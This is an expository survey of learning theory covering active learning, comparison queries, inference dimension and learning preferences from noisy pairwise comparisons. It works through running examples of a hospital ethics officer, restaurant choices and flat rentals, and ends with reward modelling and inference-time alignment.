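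For a threshold, every rule within distance r sets its limit within r of the true one. These rules disagree on at most 2r of the cases, so θ is 2. For the officer who accepts 30% of the curve, each end of her stretch can move by up to r in either direction, so θ is at most 4. For an officer who accepts nothing, any rule that accepts only a single stretch holding a fraction r of the requests is within distance r of hers. Together these rules disagree about every request, however small r is, so θ is 1/ε, or 100 when ε = 0.01.

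A rough bound on the number of questions follows from θ. If the rules have VC dimension d, those consistent with m labelled cases have an error of about d/m, so the learner needs to ask about the next case with probability at most θd/m. Passive learning needs about d/ε cases, and summing these probabilities over that many cases gives about θ·d·log(1/ε) questions, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. When θ is near 1/ε, the bound is no better than the one for random sampling.

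Halfspaces with a threshold of zero often have a small coefficient θ. If the cases are spread evenly over a sphere centred at zero, every such halfspace accepts exactly half of them, so neither verdict is rare. Dasgupta reports that about d log(d/ε) labels are enough in this case, whereas passive learning needs d/ε. Sharma proves that θ grows only as log(1/ε) for a wide range of standardised distributions, including bell curves, but can reach 1/ε if the tails are heavy enough. These results matter for preferences because a linear utility defines this kind of halfspace over the differences between options.

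But a zero threshold doesn't guarantee a saving. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) shows that some distributions over three or more features still force the learner to ask for 1/ε labels. Dasgupta builds one by giving every case on the circle a third feature equal to 1. The weight on that feature then acts as a threshold, which brings back the small arcs.

Other classes also need favourable conditions. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) finds that decision trees can be learned from few labels if the data form a regular grid and no path through the tree tests the same feature twice. Without these assumptions, the number of labels needed grows as a power of 1/ε.

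### When no rule fits every answer

If even the best rule in the class makes mistakes, CAL permanently discards it after a single answer that contradicts it, and then records wrong verdicts without asking. The A² algorithm (for "agnostic active") discards a rule only when its error rate exceeds another rule's by more than chance can explain. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011), A² never does significantly worse than passive learning, and it does much better under some conditions.

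Even the best algorithm now needs more than log(1/ε) labels. Suppose drug companies send 20% of the hospital's requests. The learner already knows the officer's rule for everyone else, but the officer accepts 55% of the company requests, and the recorded features don't predict which ones. The class contains one rule that accepts all company requests and another that rejects them all. Their errors are 9% and 11%, so with ε = 0.01 the learner must find out which is better. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 verdicts on company requests are enough for 95% confidence. A passive learner needs about 3,000 verdicts, because only one in five randomly drawn requests comes from a company.

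Choosing the cases cuts the number of verdicts needed by a factor of five here because it avoids irrelevant ones. It can't reduce the 600 by much, since every company request provides the same weak evidence. If the officer accepted 52.5% of company requests instead, the learner would need four times as many verdicts.

The general rates follow the same pattern. In the example, the error of the best rule in the class, ν, is about half the share of disputed cases. If the two rules' errors differ by ε, the officer leans towards the better one by about ε/(4ν) on those cases. Detecting this lean takes a number of labels proportional to its inverse square, or ν²/ε². Only a fraction 2ν of random cases are disputed, so random sampling needs on the order of ν/ε² labels. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that no active learner can avoid the ν²/ε² term.

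For almost two decades, nobody knew whether an active learner could match that lower bound in every concept class. The general upper bounds multiplied ν²/ε² by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, and a coefficient of 100 would more than cancel the saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed this extra factor and showed that, for every concept class, the leading term in the optimal number of queries is smaller than the passive sample complexity by a factor proportional to ν.

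*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a similar strategy for passive learning. Its algorithm looks for pairs of rules that have nearly the same error but disagree on many cases, and it handles those cases separately. In the hospital, the rule that accepts all company requests and the rule that rejects them all are such a pair. An active learner can use most of its labels on the cases where the two rules disagree.

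The 2025 theorem is compatible with Dasgupta's lower bound because the theorem compares only leading terms, which dominate when ε is small relative to ν. If some rule is perfect, ν and the leading term are both zero, but the learner can still need 1/ε labels when the officer is strict.

The theorem guarantees a smaller saving from choosing cases when the panel disagrees more. If each answer comes from a different person, ν is the average rate at which people contradict the best single rule. Up to a constant, the leading term is about a twentieth of the passive one when that rate is 5%, and about two fifths when it is 40%.

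Letting the learner leave some cases undecided can restore the exponential saving. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes an algorithm that abstains only on cases where the answers are split almost evenly. The hospital's learner could refer company requests back to the officer instead of collecting 600 verdicts to find the majority answer in a 55–45 split.

These rates assume that each reply is partly random. An officer's verdict on each request might instead be fixed but depend on a feature nobody recorded. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) suggests that choosing cases may help considerably more when verdicts are fixed, but leaves the general question open.

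### Cases that the learner composes

A *membership query*, a term from Angluin's work, asks for the label of a case that the learner has made up. Such queries solve the problem of the strict officer, who rejects almost every real request. The learner can make up a request with enormous scientific value and no privacy risk, which she accepts. It can then ask about a request halfway between this one and a rejected one, and keep halving the gap until it has located a point on her boundary. A second search finds another point, and the two points determine her boundary line. Wang and Dughmi report that membership queries reduce the labels needed for halfspaces with two features from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), whatever the distribution.

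The saving comes from asking about cases that never occur in practice. Hopkins and colleagues' lower bound for the ball still holds when the learner composes its own cases, as long as they stay inside the ball. Wang and Dughmi show that composing cases also doesn't help with rules that accept a single interval on a line. There is no region outside the line where the learner could find an easy example, so the learner still has to search for the interval piece by piece.

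People may be unable to judge a case that an algorithm has composed. In 1992 Lang and Baum tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by asking people to label images the algorithm had composed. A typical image was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, which people couldn't label reliably, and the attempt failed. The halving step produces such images by design because it mixes a case of one kind with a case of another. In *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017), Kane, Lovett and colleagues conclude that a designer should choose types of question that suit the person answering.

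A large pool of real cases can sometimes replace composed ones, because it may contain a close match for any case the learner would compose. Sharma gives conditions for halfspaces with a threshold of zero. Cases must occur near every direction or its opposite, and no hyperplane through the origin may contain a positive share of them. Under these conditions, the number of labels needed is within a logarithmic factor in d of the number needed with composed cases.

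Reducing the number of labels this way requires a larger pool of cases to choose from. Dasgupta gave an early example in which a small fraction τ of cases are of a kind that even the strictest rules split evenly. Asking about these first reduces the number of labels to log(1/ε), but the learner has to inspect on the order of 1/τ cases to find them. Sharma proves that with three or more features, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets the conditions.

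If the threshold can take any value, the pool may have to be impossibly large even for bell-curve data. Sharma cites a lower bound from *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) of about d/(ε log m) labels for a pool of m cases. Squaring the pool size only halves this number, so a hospital that goes from a thousand past requests to a million lowers the bound by at most a factor of two. Kane and colleagues instead use only real cases and also ask the person to compare pairs of them.

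## What do comparisons add to labels?

A restaurant recommender can ask a diner whether she liked a place, or which of two places she liked more. Kane and colleagues use this example to introduce a learner that asks both kinds of question. They assume that the diner has a score for every restaurant, likes those with scores above zero, and compares restaurants by the same scores. A label then gives the sign of one score, and a comparison shows which of two scores is higher.

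Comparisons are most useful where labels are least informative. A learner restricted to labels may need 94 of them to find the one stretch in 99 that the strict officer of the previous section accepts. Comparing two rejected requests shows the learner where to look next, which a "no" does not. The officer's score rises to a single peak along the curve of requests and then falls, so if she finds a request from the 51st stretch closer to acceptable than one from the 50th, the peak lies further along. The learner can find the right stretch with seven comparisons by halving the range each time, then use one label to confirm that the officer accepts it.

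Most collections of cases don't lie along a curve, so the learner needs a more general way to draw conclusions from comparisons.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the diner's score for a restaurant is a weighted sum of its spiciness and liveliness, each rated from 0 to 10, plus a constant. The signs of the weights are unknown, so she may like or dislike either quality. The learner asks her about three restaurants, and she says she liked them all.

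| Restaurant | Spiciness | Liveliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 4 |

These labels fit a diner who likes every place whose two ratings add up to more than 8, but they also fit one who likes every place whose ratings add up to less than 12. The two diners disagree about restaurant D, which has a 6 for both qualities.

Now suppose she says that she liked B more than A, and C more than B. That rules out the second diner, who would have liked A most. Because the score is a weighted sum, the same change in ratings always changes the score by the same amount, whichever restaurant it starts from. Going from A to B (one point less spicy, two points livelier) raises the score, and so does going from A to C (two points spicier). Making both changes from A leads to D, so D scores higher than A and she must like it. Going from B to C also raises the score, and making that change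 from A leads to a restaurant with ratings of 8 and 2, so she must like that one as well.

In general, she likes every place that the learner can reach from A by adding non-negative multiples of these moves. If restaurants were spread evenly over all possible ratings, the learner could classify 47% of them using the three labels and two comparisons. It could classify only the 2% inside the triangle ABC using the labels alone. The same reasoning works in reverse for places she disliked.

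### Inference dimension

The *inference dimension* of a concept class measures how readily answers about some cases determine the labels of others. It is the smallest number k such that, whichever rule in the class is true, any k cases include at least one whose label follows from the answers to all possible questions about the other k − 1.

With labels alone, the inference dimension is always one more than the star number from the previous section, so it is 3 for thresholds on a line and infinite for half-planes, which are halfspaces with two features. If the learner can also ask for comparisons, the inference dimension of half-planes is 5.

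Kane and colleagues turn this property into an algorithm for labelling a large pool of cases:

1. Draw 4k random cases from those whose labels are still unknown.
2. Ask the person enough questions to sort these cases by score and to find where the acceptable ones begin.
3. Work out every label in the pool that follows from the answers, and drop those cases.
4. Repeat until no case is left.

For half-planes, each round uses 20 restaurants. Sorting them takes at most 69 comparisons, and a binary search then uses at most five labels to find where the liked ones begin, so a round needs at most 74 answers.

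To see how much a round settles, suppose we draw a 21st restaurant at random from the remaining pool. Since the inference dimension is 5, at least one of the 21 has a label that follows from answers about the others. If we set that one aside, the same is true of the remaining 20, and so on until only four are left. At least 17 of the 21 labels therefore follow from answers about the other 20 restaurants. The 21st restaurant is equally likely to be any of the 21, so the chance that its label follows from answers about the first 20 is at least 17/21, or about 81%. Each round therefore settles at least that share of the remaining pool on average.

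With a pool of a thousand restaurants, five rounds leave fewer than one unsettled on average and require at most 370 answers. With a million, nine rounds and 666 answers are enough. In general, labeling n cases takes on the order of k log k log n questions.

This also gives a PAC guarantee. The learner collects as many unlabelled cases as passive learning needs, which is on the order of 1/ε for half-planes. It labels them all with this algorithm, then runs any passive learning method on the labelled cases. In the plane, on the order of log(1/ε) questions are therefore enough under every distribution, whereas a learner that asks only for labels can need on the order of 1/ε.

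### Three or more features

If the inference dimension is infinite, some distributions again require on the order of 1/ε questions. When none of k labels follows from answers about the other cases, the learner has to ask about all k cases. Each question involves at most two cases, so this takes at least k/2 questions.

Kane and colleagues construct such sets of any size for halfspaces with three features. One rule accepts every case in the set, and for each case another rule rejects only that case. The scores grow so steeply from one case to the next that all these rules rank the cases in the same order of distance from the boundary. Until the learner asks about the one rejected case, it gets the same labels and comparisons as it would if every case were accepted.

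The construction relies on scores of vastly different sizes. Let η be the smallest score in the pool divided by the largest, ignoring signs. This ratio is a form of *margin*, the gap between the boundary and the nearest case. If η is known to be above some limit, the number of questions is on the order of d log(1/η) log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. Even a tiny margin helps, because η appears only inside a logarithm. The factor d cannot be removed, because with enough features, Kane and colleagues can construct n cases that have a large margin and still require on the order of n questions.

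Limited precision also rules out the hard sets. If every feature is a whole number from 0 to M, the number of questions is on the order of d log M log(1/ε), again up to smaller factors. The proof extends the restaurant example. Suppose m liked cases are sorted by score, and consider the m − 1 moves from each case to the next. There are 2^(m−1) ways to choose some of these moves to add up, but each sum consists of d whole numbers between −mM and mM, so there are at most (2mM + 1)^d different sums. When m is large enough that 2^(m−1) exceeds this limit, two different selections must have the same sum. Setting those sums equal and rearranging gives one of the cases as the lowest-scoring case plus non-negative multiples of moves between cases ranked below it, so its label follows from the answers about the others.

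This result covers rules on yes/no features, such as a hospital policy that gives each feature a weight. A set of d features allows 2^d possible requests, and classifying all of them with labels alone can take a number of questions exponential in d. With comparisons, d² questions are enough, up to logarithmic factors. No other kind of yes/no question could do much better, because the number of different halfspaces on these requests is exponential in d².

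More detailed comparisons can remove the need for either condition. In later work, Kane, Lovett and Moran let the learner ask whether one score is more than twice another, or more than any other multiple it chooses. Hopkins and colleagues consider such questions over-complicated. A diner may know that she preferred one restaurant without knowing whether she liked it more than twice as much.

### Average cases instead of worst cases

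Even with comparisons, some sets of cases include none whose label follows from answers about the rest, but a random draw may almost never produce such a set. Hopkins and colleagues therefore define the *average inference dimension*, a function of n that bounds, for every rule in the class, the probability that n random cases form such a set.

For halfspaces, they prove that this probability is at most about 2^(−n²/(d log d)), up to a constant in the exponent, under two conditions on the distribution. The probability that a case lies further than dα from the centre must be at most a constant divided by α, and the probability that it lies within α of any given hyperplane must be at most a constant times α. The conditions need only hold after the features have been rescaled or recombined. They hold for bell curves, for cases spread evenly through a convex region, and for some distributions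 with fat tails. They fail for yes/no features, since all the requests with patient consent lie on one hyperplane, but the result for limited precision covers such features.

The proof discards the one-third of cases nearest the boundary and the one-third furthest from it. The scores of the remaining cases are then very likely to be similar enough in size for the margin result to apply.

The table gives the results of Hopkins and colleagues for halfspaces when cases are spread evenly through a ball. Rows with random cases count the cases drawn, and rows with chosen questions count the questions. The table omits constants and some logarithmic factors. The last three entries for labels alone also omit factors that depend only on d.

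| Questions | Learner may err on a fraction ε | Learner never errs but may abstain on a fraction ε |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, random cases | d/ε | (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) |
| Labels, chosen | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) |
| Labels and comparisons, random cases | at least 1/ε | at most d/ε |
| Labels and comparisons, chosen | d log(1/ε) | at most d log²(1/ε) |

The large saving in the middle column requires both comparisons and a learner that can choose its questions. For example, an officer who accepts every request and one who uses the same weights but rejects the worst 2% answer every comparison identically. A learner given random cases can't tell them apart until it sees one of the worst 2%.

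Hopkins and colleagues reach the d log(1/ε) bound by using comparisons to learn the weights and labels to find the threshold. Comparisons reduce learning the weights to learning a halfspace whose threshold is zero, which takes few chosen questions when the distribution is well behaved. The learner then ranks the cases by the learned weights and finds the threshold by binary search. It must know the distribution of cases, unless the features are already standardised.

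### Learners that may abstain

The right-hand column of the table is about *reliable and probably useful* learning, which Rivest and Sloan proposed in the 1980s. The learner must never give a wrong verdict, but it may answer "I don't know". Here the error ε is the fraction of cases on which it abstains. Kane and colleagues' algorithm works like this if it stops early, because it gives a verdict only when the answers determine it. A hospital could apply these verdicts automatically and refer the remaining requests to its ethics officer.

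This kind of learner is impractical with labels alone when there are many features. If the officer has accepted every request so far, the learner can be certain only about requests that lie between accepted ones, like the restaurants inside triangle ABC. In high dimensions, random cases rarely surround another case. Ignoring constant factors, the formula for random labels gives about 10¹¹ cases for ten features and ε = 0.01, and adding comparisons reduces this to about d/ε, or 1,000.

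*Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) shows that every sample of cases in the plane contains five whose labels and comparisons determine all the other labels in the sample. A learner can therefore process a stream of cases while storing only a fixed number of them.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) uses inference dimension to protect a learner from manipulation. The learner receives T cases one at a time. For each case, it predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label. An adversary can insert cases of its choice. Abstaining on an inserted case isn't penalized, but the learner can't tell which cases were inserted. For a class with inference dimension k, the total number of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions grows as T^(1−1/k), ignoring logarithmic factors.

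Edelman and Goel also introduce the certificate dimension, a weaker notion that relaxes the requirements tied to numerical scores. It is 3 for half-planes, which gives a bound that grows as T^(2/3) for T cases. For a million cases, the bound is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### When people answer wrongly

One wrong comparison can lead the learner to false conclusions about many cases it never queried. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that tolerates some errors. It is intended for tasks where comparisons are much easier to get than labels. For example, a doctor can easily judge which of two patients is worse off, but a precise assessment of a patient's health may require an invasive test.

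The algorithm sorts a sample using the comparisons and cuts the sorted list into groups. It then uses binary search to find the group where the verdict changes, taking the majority of a few labels from each group it checks. It needs about as many labels as learning a threshold on a line does, however many features there are. Some labels are always necessary, because adding the same amount to every score can change the labels but not the comparisons.

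The number of comparisons still depends on the concept class. If at most about a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the total number of questions is about dθ, where θ is the disagreement coefficient from the previous section. For a strict officer, the total can therefore be of order 1/ε again, although few of the questions are requests for labels.

Comparisons save more when labels become less reliable near the boundary. Xu and colleagues describe this with a parameter κ, which is 1 if labels remain clearly better than chance everywhere and larger if they approach chance. For halfspaces under well-behaved distributions, labels alone require about d(1/ε)^(2κ−2) questions. Adding comparisons turns this product into a sum, (1/ε)^(2κ−2) + d. With d = 10 features, ε = 0.01 and κ = 1.5, that is 110 questions instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

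However, the comparisons have to be very accurate. Suppose 1% of requests are acceptable but the officer's comparisons place them just below another 1% that are unacceptable. Only about two in 10,000 random pairs are in the wrong order, but any cut-off on the sorted list misjudges at least 1% of requests. Xu and colleagues prove that if labels serve only to find the cut-off, an error of ε requires a comparison error rate on the order of ε² or lower. Only pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable request count towards this rate, so mistakes in ranking two acceptable requests do no harm.

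Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, adapted the deduction method to handle wrong answers. They assume that each label and comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + λ, and that a person who is asked the same question again gives the same answer, so repetition can't correct mistakes. The learner collects comparisons among many cases and finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. With high probability, no case in this ranking is far from its true position, so the learner draws conclusions only from the order of cases that are well apart. It may abstain on some cases, but it probably labels all the others correctly.

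For half-planes, the number of questions still grows only as log(1/ε). But the bound contains the factor 1/λ¹⁰, so it is about a thousand times larger for people who are right 70% of the time than for people who are right 90% of the time. The result shows how the number of questions grows with the required accuracy, but it isn't a usable estimate for a survey.

It also assumes that people remain better than chance by a fixed amount even when two options are almost equal, which isn't true under the Bradley–Terry model. Hopkins and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of 1/ε, even in the plane, when labels and comparisons both become unreliable in this way. They conclude that in this setting the main advantage of comparisons is reliability.

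Comparisons can still reduce the number of questions by a constant factor. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated annotators using crowdsourced ratings of how positive words are. A learner that chose single words to label needed 1,310 questions to reach 75% accuracy. A learner that showed four words per question and asked for the most positive or most negative one, along with its label, needed 468.

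In a separate test with real people, the richer questions took longer to answer. Giving a label took 4.4 seconds on average, while choosing from four words and giving a label took 6.5. At those speeds, the total time falls from about 95 minutes to 51, a smaller percentage reduction than in the number of questions.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also checked the assumption that one score determines both labels and comparisons. They used standard numerical representations of words and images, and fitted a linear boundary between, for example, positive and negative words. People's ratings rose roughly linearly with distance from the boundary. The same was true for ratings of the beauty of photographs and the apparent age of faces. This supports the assumption for judgments on a single familiar scale, but moral judgments may differ.

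### More than two verdicts

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the hospital can release records in ten forms, from complete files to summary statistics, and the best form depends on the risk of re-identification. In a comparison, a person now considers a single request and chooses which of two forms suits it better. People make the same kind of comparison when they choose the better of two summaries written by a language model.

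*Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) compares these questions with asking directly for the best of k options. If requests are random, the comparisons may add nothing. In the worst case, a learner that sees all 45 comparisons of the ten forms for every request still needs on the order of k/ε requests, the same as one that sees only the best form. The proof uses pairs of rules that rank all the options identically on every request in a set except one, where they disagree about the best option. The learner can't distinguish the two rules until it draws that request.

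Comparisons can help more when the learner chooses its questions. If the forms are ordered by risk, the learner only has to find the nine risk levels at which the best form changes. To keep the total error below 1%, it can locate each level with ten comparisons of the two neighbouring forms, or 90 in all. Finding the best of all ten forms for each of those requests would take nine comparisons per request, or up to 810. If the order of the forms is unknown, the learner can work it out from comparisons on the least and most risky requests, which takes roughly 2k log₂ k comparisons for k forms, or 66 here. In general, Yona and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons is on the order of k log(1/ε), compared with k² log(1/ε) for finding the best option each time, up to logarithmic factors in k.

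Their proof applies when a single feature determines the best option. With more features, an option can border many others, and the learner may not have a list of them. Yona and colleagues tested a practical version of the method on drawings from 345 categories, with a linear model supplying the answers in place of a person. When the learner had a list of which categories bordered each other, it needed fewer comparisons than methods that ran a knockout tournament for each drawing. The advantage was smaller with 15 features per drawing instead of five, because each category then bordered more of the others.

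## What can be learned from comparisons of randomly drawn pairs?

A letting agent who shows a tenant two flats at a time and notes which she prefers collects comparisons but no labels. If the agent shows whatever happens to be on the market, the pairs are random. From these comparisons, the agent may be able to predict the tenant's later choices but still learn little about how she weighs rent against space.

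### Predicting choices when answers are error-free

As the first section explained, when utility is linear, each comparison labels the difference between two options, and the rule that determines the labels is a halfspace with threshold zero. For example, suppose one flat costs £100 a month less than another but is 10 m² smaller. If we measure the rent saved in hundreds of pounds and size in tens of square metres, the tenant's choice between the flats labels the point (1, −1).

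Results about halfspaces therefore apply here. Ge and colleagues conclude that if the tenant never errs, O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) random comparisons are enough to predict her preference on new pairs, whatever the distribution of pairs. With ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 260 comparisons, ignoring constants. A linear program can efficiently find weights that fit all the answers.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of flats. Without features, ranking a thousand flats takes at least 8,530 comparisons, since each answer at best halves the number of possible rankings. With ten features, the learner can use a few hundred answers to predict the tenant's preferences among flats the tenant has never seen.

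### The cost of near-ties

Real tenants choose inconsistently between similar flats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two flats differ in utility by 0.01, the tenant picks the better one 50.25% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 240,000 answers are enough to identify the better flat with 95% confidence. If the difference is 0.001, about 24 million answers are enough.

Ge and colleagues base a lower bound on near-tied pairs. A PAC guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including one that always presents the same near-tied pair. The learner's error is then 0 or 100%, depending on whether it orders that pair correctly. Ge and colleagues choose a pair for which the answers favour the correct order by only e^(−1/ε), and conclude that the number of answers needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. Their argument supports the stronger conclusion that no finite number of answers is enough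 for every distribution, because the pair can be arbitrarily close to a tie.

The result covers any noise model in which the chance of a mistake rises smoothly to 50% as the utility difference shrinks to zero. That includes Bradley–Terry and its main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which the noise follows a bell curve. It doesn't cover a person who errs at a fixed rate below 50% no matter how close the options are in utility.

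The difficulty comes from how Ge and colleagues count errors. They compare the learned order with the tenant's true preference and count every reversed pair equally, although giving her the worse of these two flats lowers her utility by only 0.01.

Suppose we instead measure error by the share of replies mispredicted. A learner with the right order mispredicts 49.75% of the tenant's replies, and one with the wrong order mispredicts 50.25%, so the mistake adds half a percentage point. Minimizing this error is agnostic learning, with the true utility as the best rule. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons are enough to bring the error within ε of the minimum, under every distribution.

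The same number of comparisons is also enough to limit the utility lost. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a pair with utility difference g adds tanh(g/2) to the misprediction rate on that pair. Ge and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so g is at most 1 and the increase is at least 0.46g. An agent who uses the learned utility to choose between two random flats therefore loses at most about 2.2ε of utility on average, and the lower bound does not prevent this.

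A small difference in utility in a preference model can be a large one in reality, because the model measures utility relative to the noise in people's answers. If a leaflet describes two treatments so badly that patients choose almost at random, the model rates the treatments as nearly tied, even if one is far better for the patients.

### Conditions on the noise and the pairs

A learner that must get the order right needs near-ties to be rare. The *Tsybakov noise condition* limits how many pairs have an error rate close to 50%. For every t, the probability that a random pair has an error rate above 1/2 − t must be at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α allows fewer near-ties.

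Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate exceeds 1/2 − t only if the utility difference is below about 4t. If small differences are not unusually common, the probability of drawing such a pair is roughly proportional to t, which corresponds to α = 1/2.

Ge and colleagues combine this condition with one on the pairs. The features must be standardised, and their distribution must have thin tails, some density everywhere near the centre, and no sharp peaks. Under both conditions, an algorithm that Diakonikolas and others published in 2021 predicts preferences from a number of comparisons that grows as a power of d/ε. The theorem gives the exponent only as O(1/α), so it shows that learning is feasible but can't be used to calculate how many answers to collect. Yes/no features fail the condition on the pairs because they concentrate the pairs on a few points.

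*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar condition for utilities represented by neural networks. The condition's parameter runs from 0, which assumes nothing about near-ties, to 1, where answers are error-free, and the bounds get sharper as preferences become clearer.

According to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the number of answers needed depends on two properties of the data, margin (the utility difference between two options) and connectivity. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that an error in the estimated utilities reverses the estimated order of a pair only if the error is larger than the pair's margin.

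The size of those errors depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. Suppose the learner estimates a separate utility for each home, and the agent asks the tenant to compare flats only with flats and cottages only with cottages. The answers won't show whether the tenant prefers the best cottage to the best flat, however many the agent collects. A few comparisons between flats and cottages make an estimate possible, but it stays imprecise until there are more of them.

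### Recovering the weights from error-free answers

If every pair contains one flat that is both cheaper and larger, as in the first section's example, the tenant's answers don't depend on her weights. Ge and colleagues show how far off the learner can then be. The weights of a tenant who cares only about rent and one who cares only about size are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 from one of them. For at least one of the two tenants, the learner is at least that far off at least half the time. Ge and colleagues' slides also give a simpler case, where every question repeats the same pair.

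When answers contain no errors, only pairs that force a trade-off give information about the weights. If the tenant chooses to pay £100 more for an extra 10 m², the space is worth at least £100 to her. With two features, each such pair tests one exchange rate, so the learner is looking for a threshold on a line. If her rate is £50 per 10 m² but the market offers only rates below £30 or above £80, the learner can never narrow her rate further than between £30 and £80. If the market offers rates all around hers, n trade-offs narrow it to a range whose width is proportional to 1/n. A learner that chooses its own pairs can test the rates it needs.

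### How mistakes reveal the strength of a preference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even pairs without a trade-off are informative, because how often someone chooses an option depends on the utility difference. Suppose the tenant's true weights are 1 for each £100 saved and 0.5 for each 10 m². If a flat is £100 cheaper and 10 m² larger than its rival, its utility is 1.5 higher and she picks it 82% of the time. If it is instead 20 m² larger, its utility is 2 higher and she picks it 88% of the time.

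The learner can convert the two frequencies back into 1.5 and 2. The second 10 m² accounts for the difference of 0.5, which leaves 1 for the £100. An extra 10 m² is therefore worth £50 to her, although she never had to trade money for space in either pair. With a thousand answers to each pair, the estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.13. A tenant who never erred would pick the better flat every time in both pairs, and the learner would find out nothing about her exchange rate.

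The standard way to estimate the weights is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound its error after n comparisons. If the pairs vary in every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

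where ŵ is the estimate, w the true weights and C a constant. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers.

The subscript Σ means that the data determine how the bound measures distance. The square of the left-hand side is the squared error in the estimated utility difference, averaged over the n pairs in the data. A small value means the estimated differences are accurate for pairs like those the tenant saw, but the estimated weights may still be far off.

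To bound the ordinary distance between the weights, we divide by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which measures how much the pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. If the two pairs in the example are equally common, this eigenvalue is 0.073. If the agent replaced the second pair with a trade-off of £100 against 10 m², the eigenvalue would be 1. The bound would then require about a fourteenth as many answers for the same accuracy, if γ stayed the same.

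The factor γ is the product of the two choice probabilities at the largest utility difference the model allows. It is about 1/4 when that difference is close to zero but only 0.018 when the difference is 4, which makes the bound on n about 200 times larger. A very decisive tenant's choice frequencies are all close to 100%, so she is hard to learn from for the same reason as a tenant who never errs.

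### When the noise model is wrong

Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other noise models, provided the curve linking utility differences to choice probabilities meets a curvature condition. The learner must still be given the curve. Suppose the tenant answers one question in ten at random. The two frequencies fall to 79% and 84%, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives weights of 0.92 and 0.38. The fit therefore puts the value of 10 m² at £41 instead of £50, and collecting more answers would narrow the confidence interval around £41 without correcting the error.

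Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of utilities matches the true choice frequencies, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to those frequencies on average. This average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the distribution of pairs can change the fitted model.

For example, suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are drawn equally often, the fit gives the three options the same utility. If the first two pairs are each drawn ten times as often as the third, the fit predicts that the person picks A over C 78% of the time, when they actually pick C over A 70% of the time.

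### Picking the best option

An agent may use the estimates to pick a flat from the whole market, but the data may barely cover the option with the highest estimated utility. Suppose a houseboat appears in one comparison out of a thousand, and the tenant happens to choose it. If being a houseboat is a feature of its own, maximum likelihood gives that feature the largest weight allowed, and the agent recommends the houseboat. The bound on the average error still holds, because a single pair hardly affects the average.

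Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the option with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 units of utility on average, however many comparisons the learner has. They propose a pessimistic method instead. The learner finds all the weights compatible with the data, allowing for estimation error, and picks the option whose lowest utility under any of these weights is highest. The loss then shrinks as √(d/n), provided the data cover the best option well, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

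Zhu and colleagues see this as a reason for the common practice of penalising a language model that moves far from its original behaviour while being trained on a learned utility. The penalty keeps the model's responses close to those that people compared.

### Learning a partial comparison rule

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) drops the assumption that utility is linear. For example, a hospital's language model might write k draft replies to each request, and an officer marks each draft as acceptable or not. After seeing her marks on m requests, the learner gets k drafts for a new request and must pick an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − ε.

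The learner turns the marks into comparisons. If exactly one of two drafts is acceptable, that draft wins. Otherwise, the learner discards the pair. This gives a *partial* comparison rule, which is defined only for some pairs. Hanneke and colleagues define the *alignment dimension* as the largest number of pairs on which the rules in the class can produce every pattern of winners. This is the VC dimension of the partial comparison rules. They prove that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.

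The alignment dimension can be finite even when the officer's verdicts are unpredictable. Suppose the drafts differ in how much they disclose. The officer always accepts the least revealing possible reply, but how much more disclosure she accepts varies from request to request with no pattern. The class of verdicts then has infinite VC dimension. But a more revealing draft never beats a less revealing one, so the alignment dimension is zero. The learner can pick the least revealing draft without any training data.

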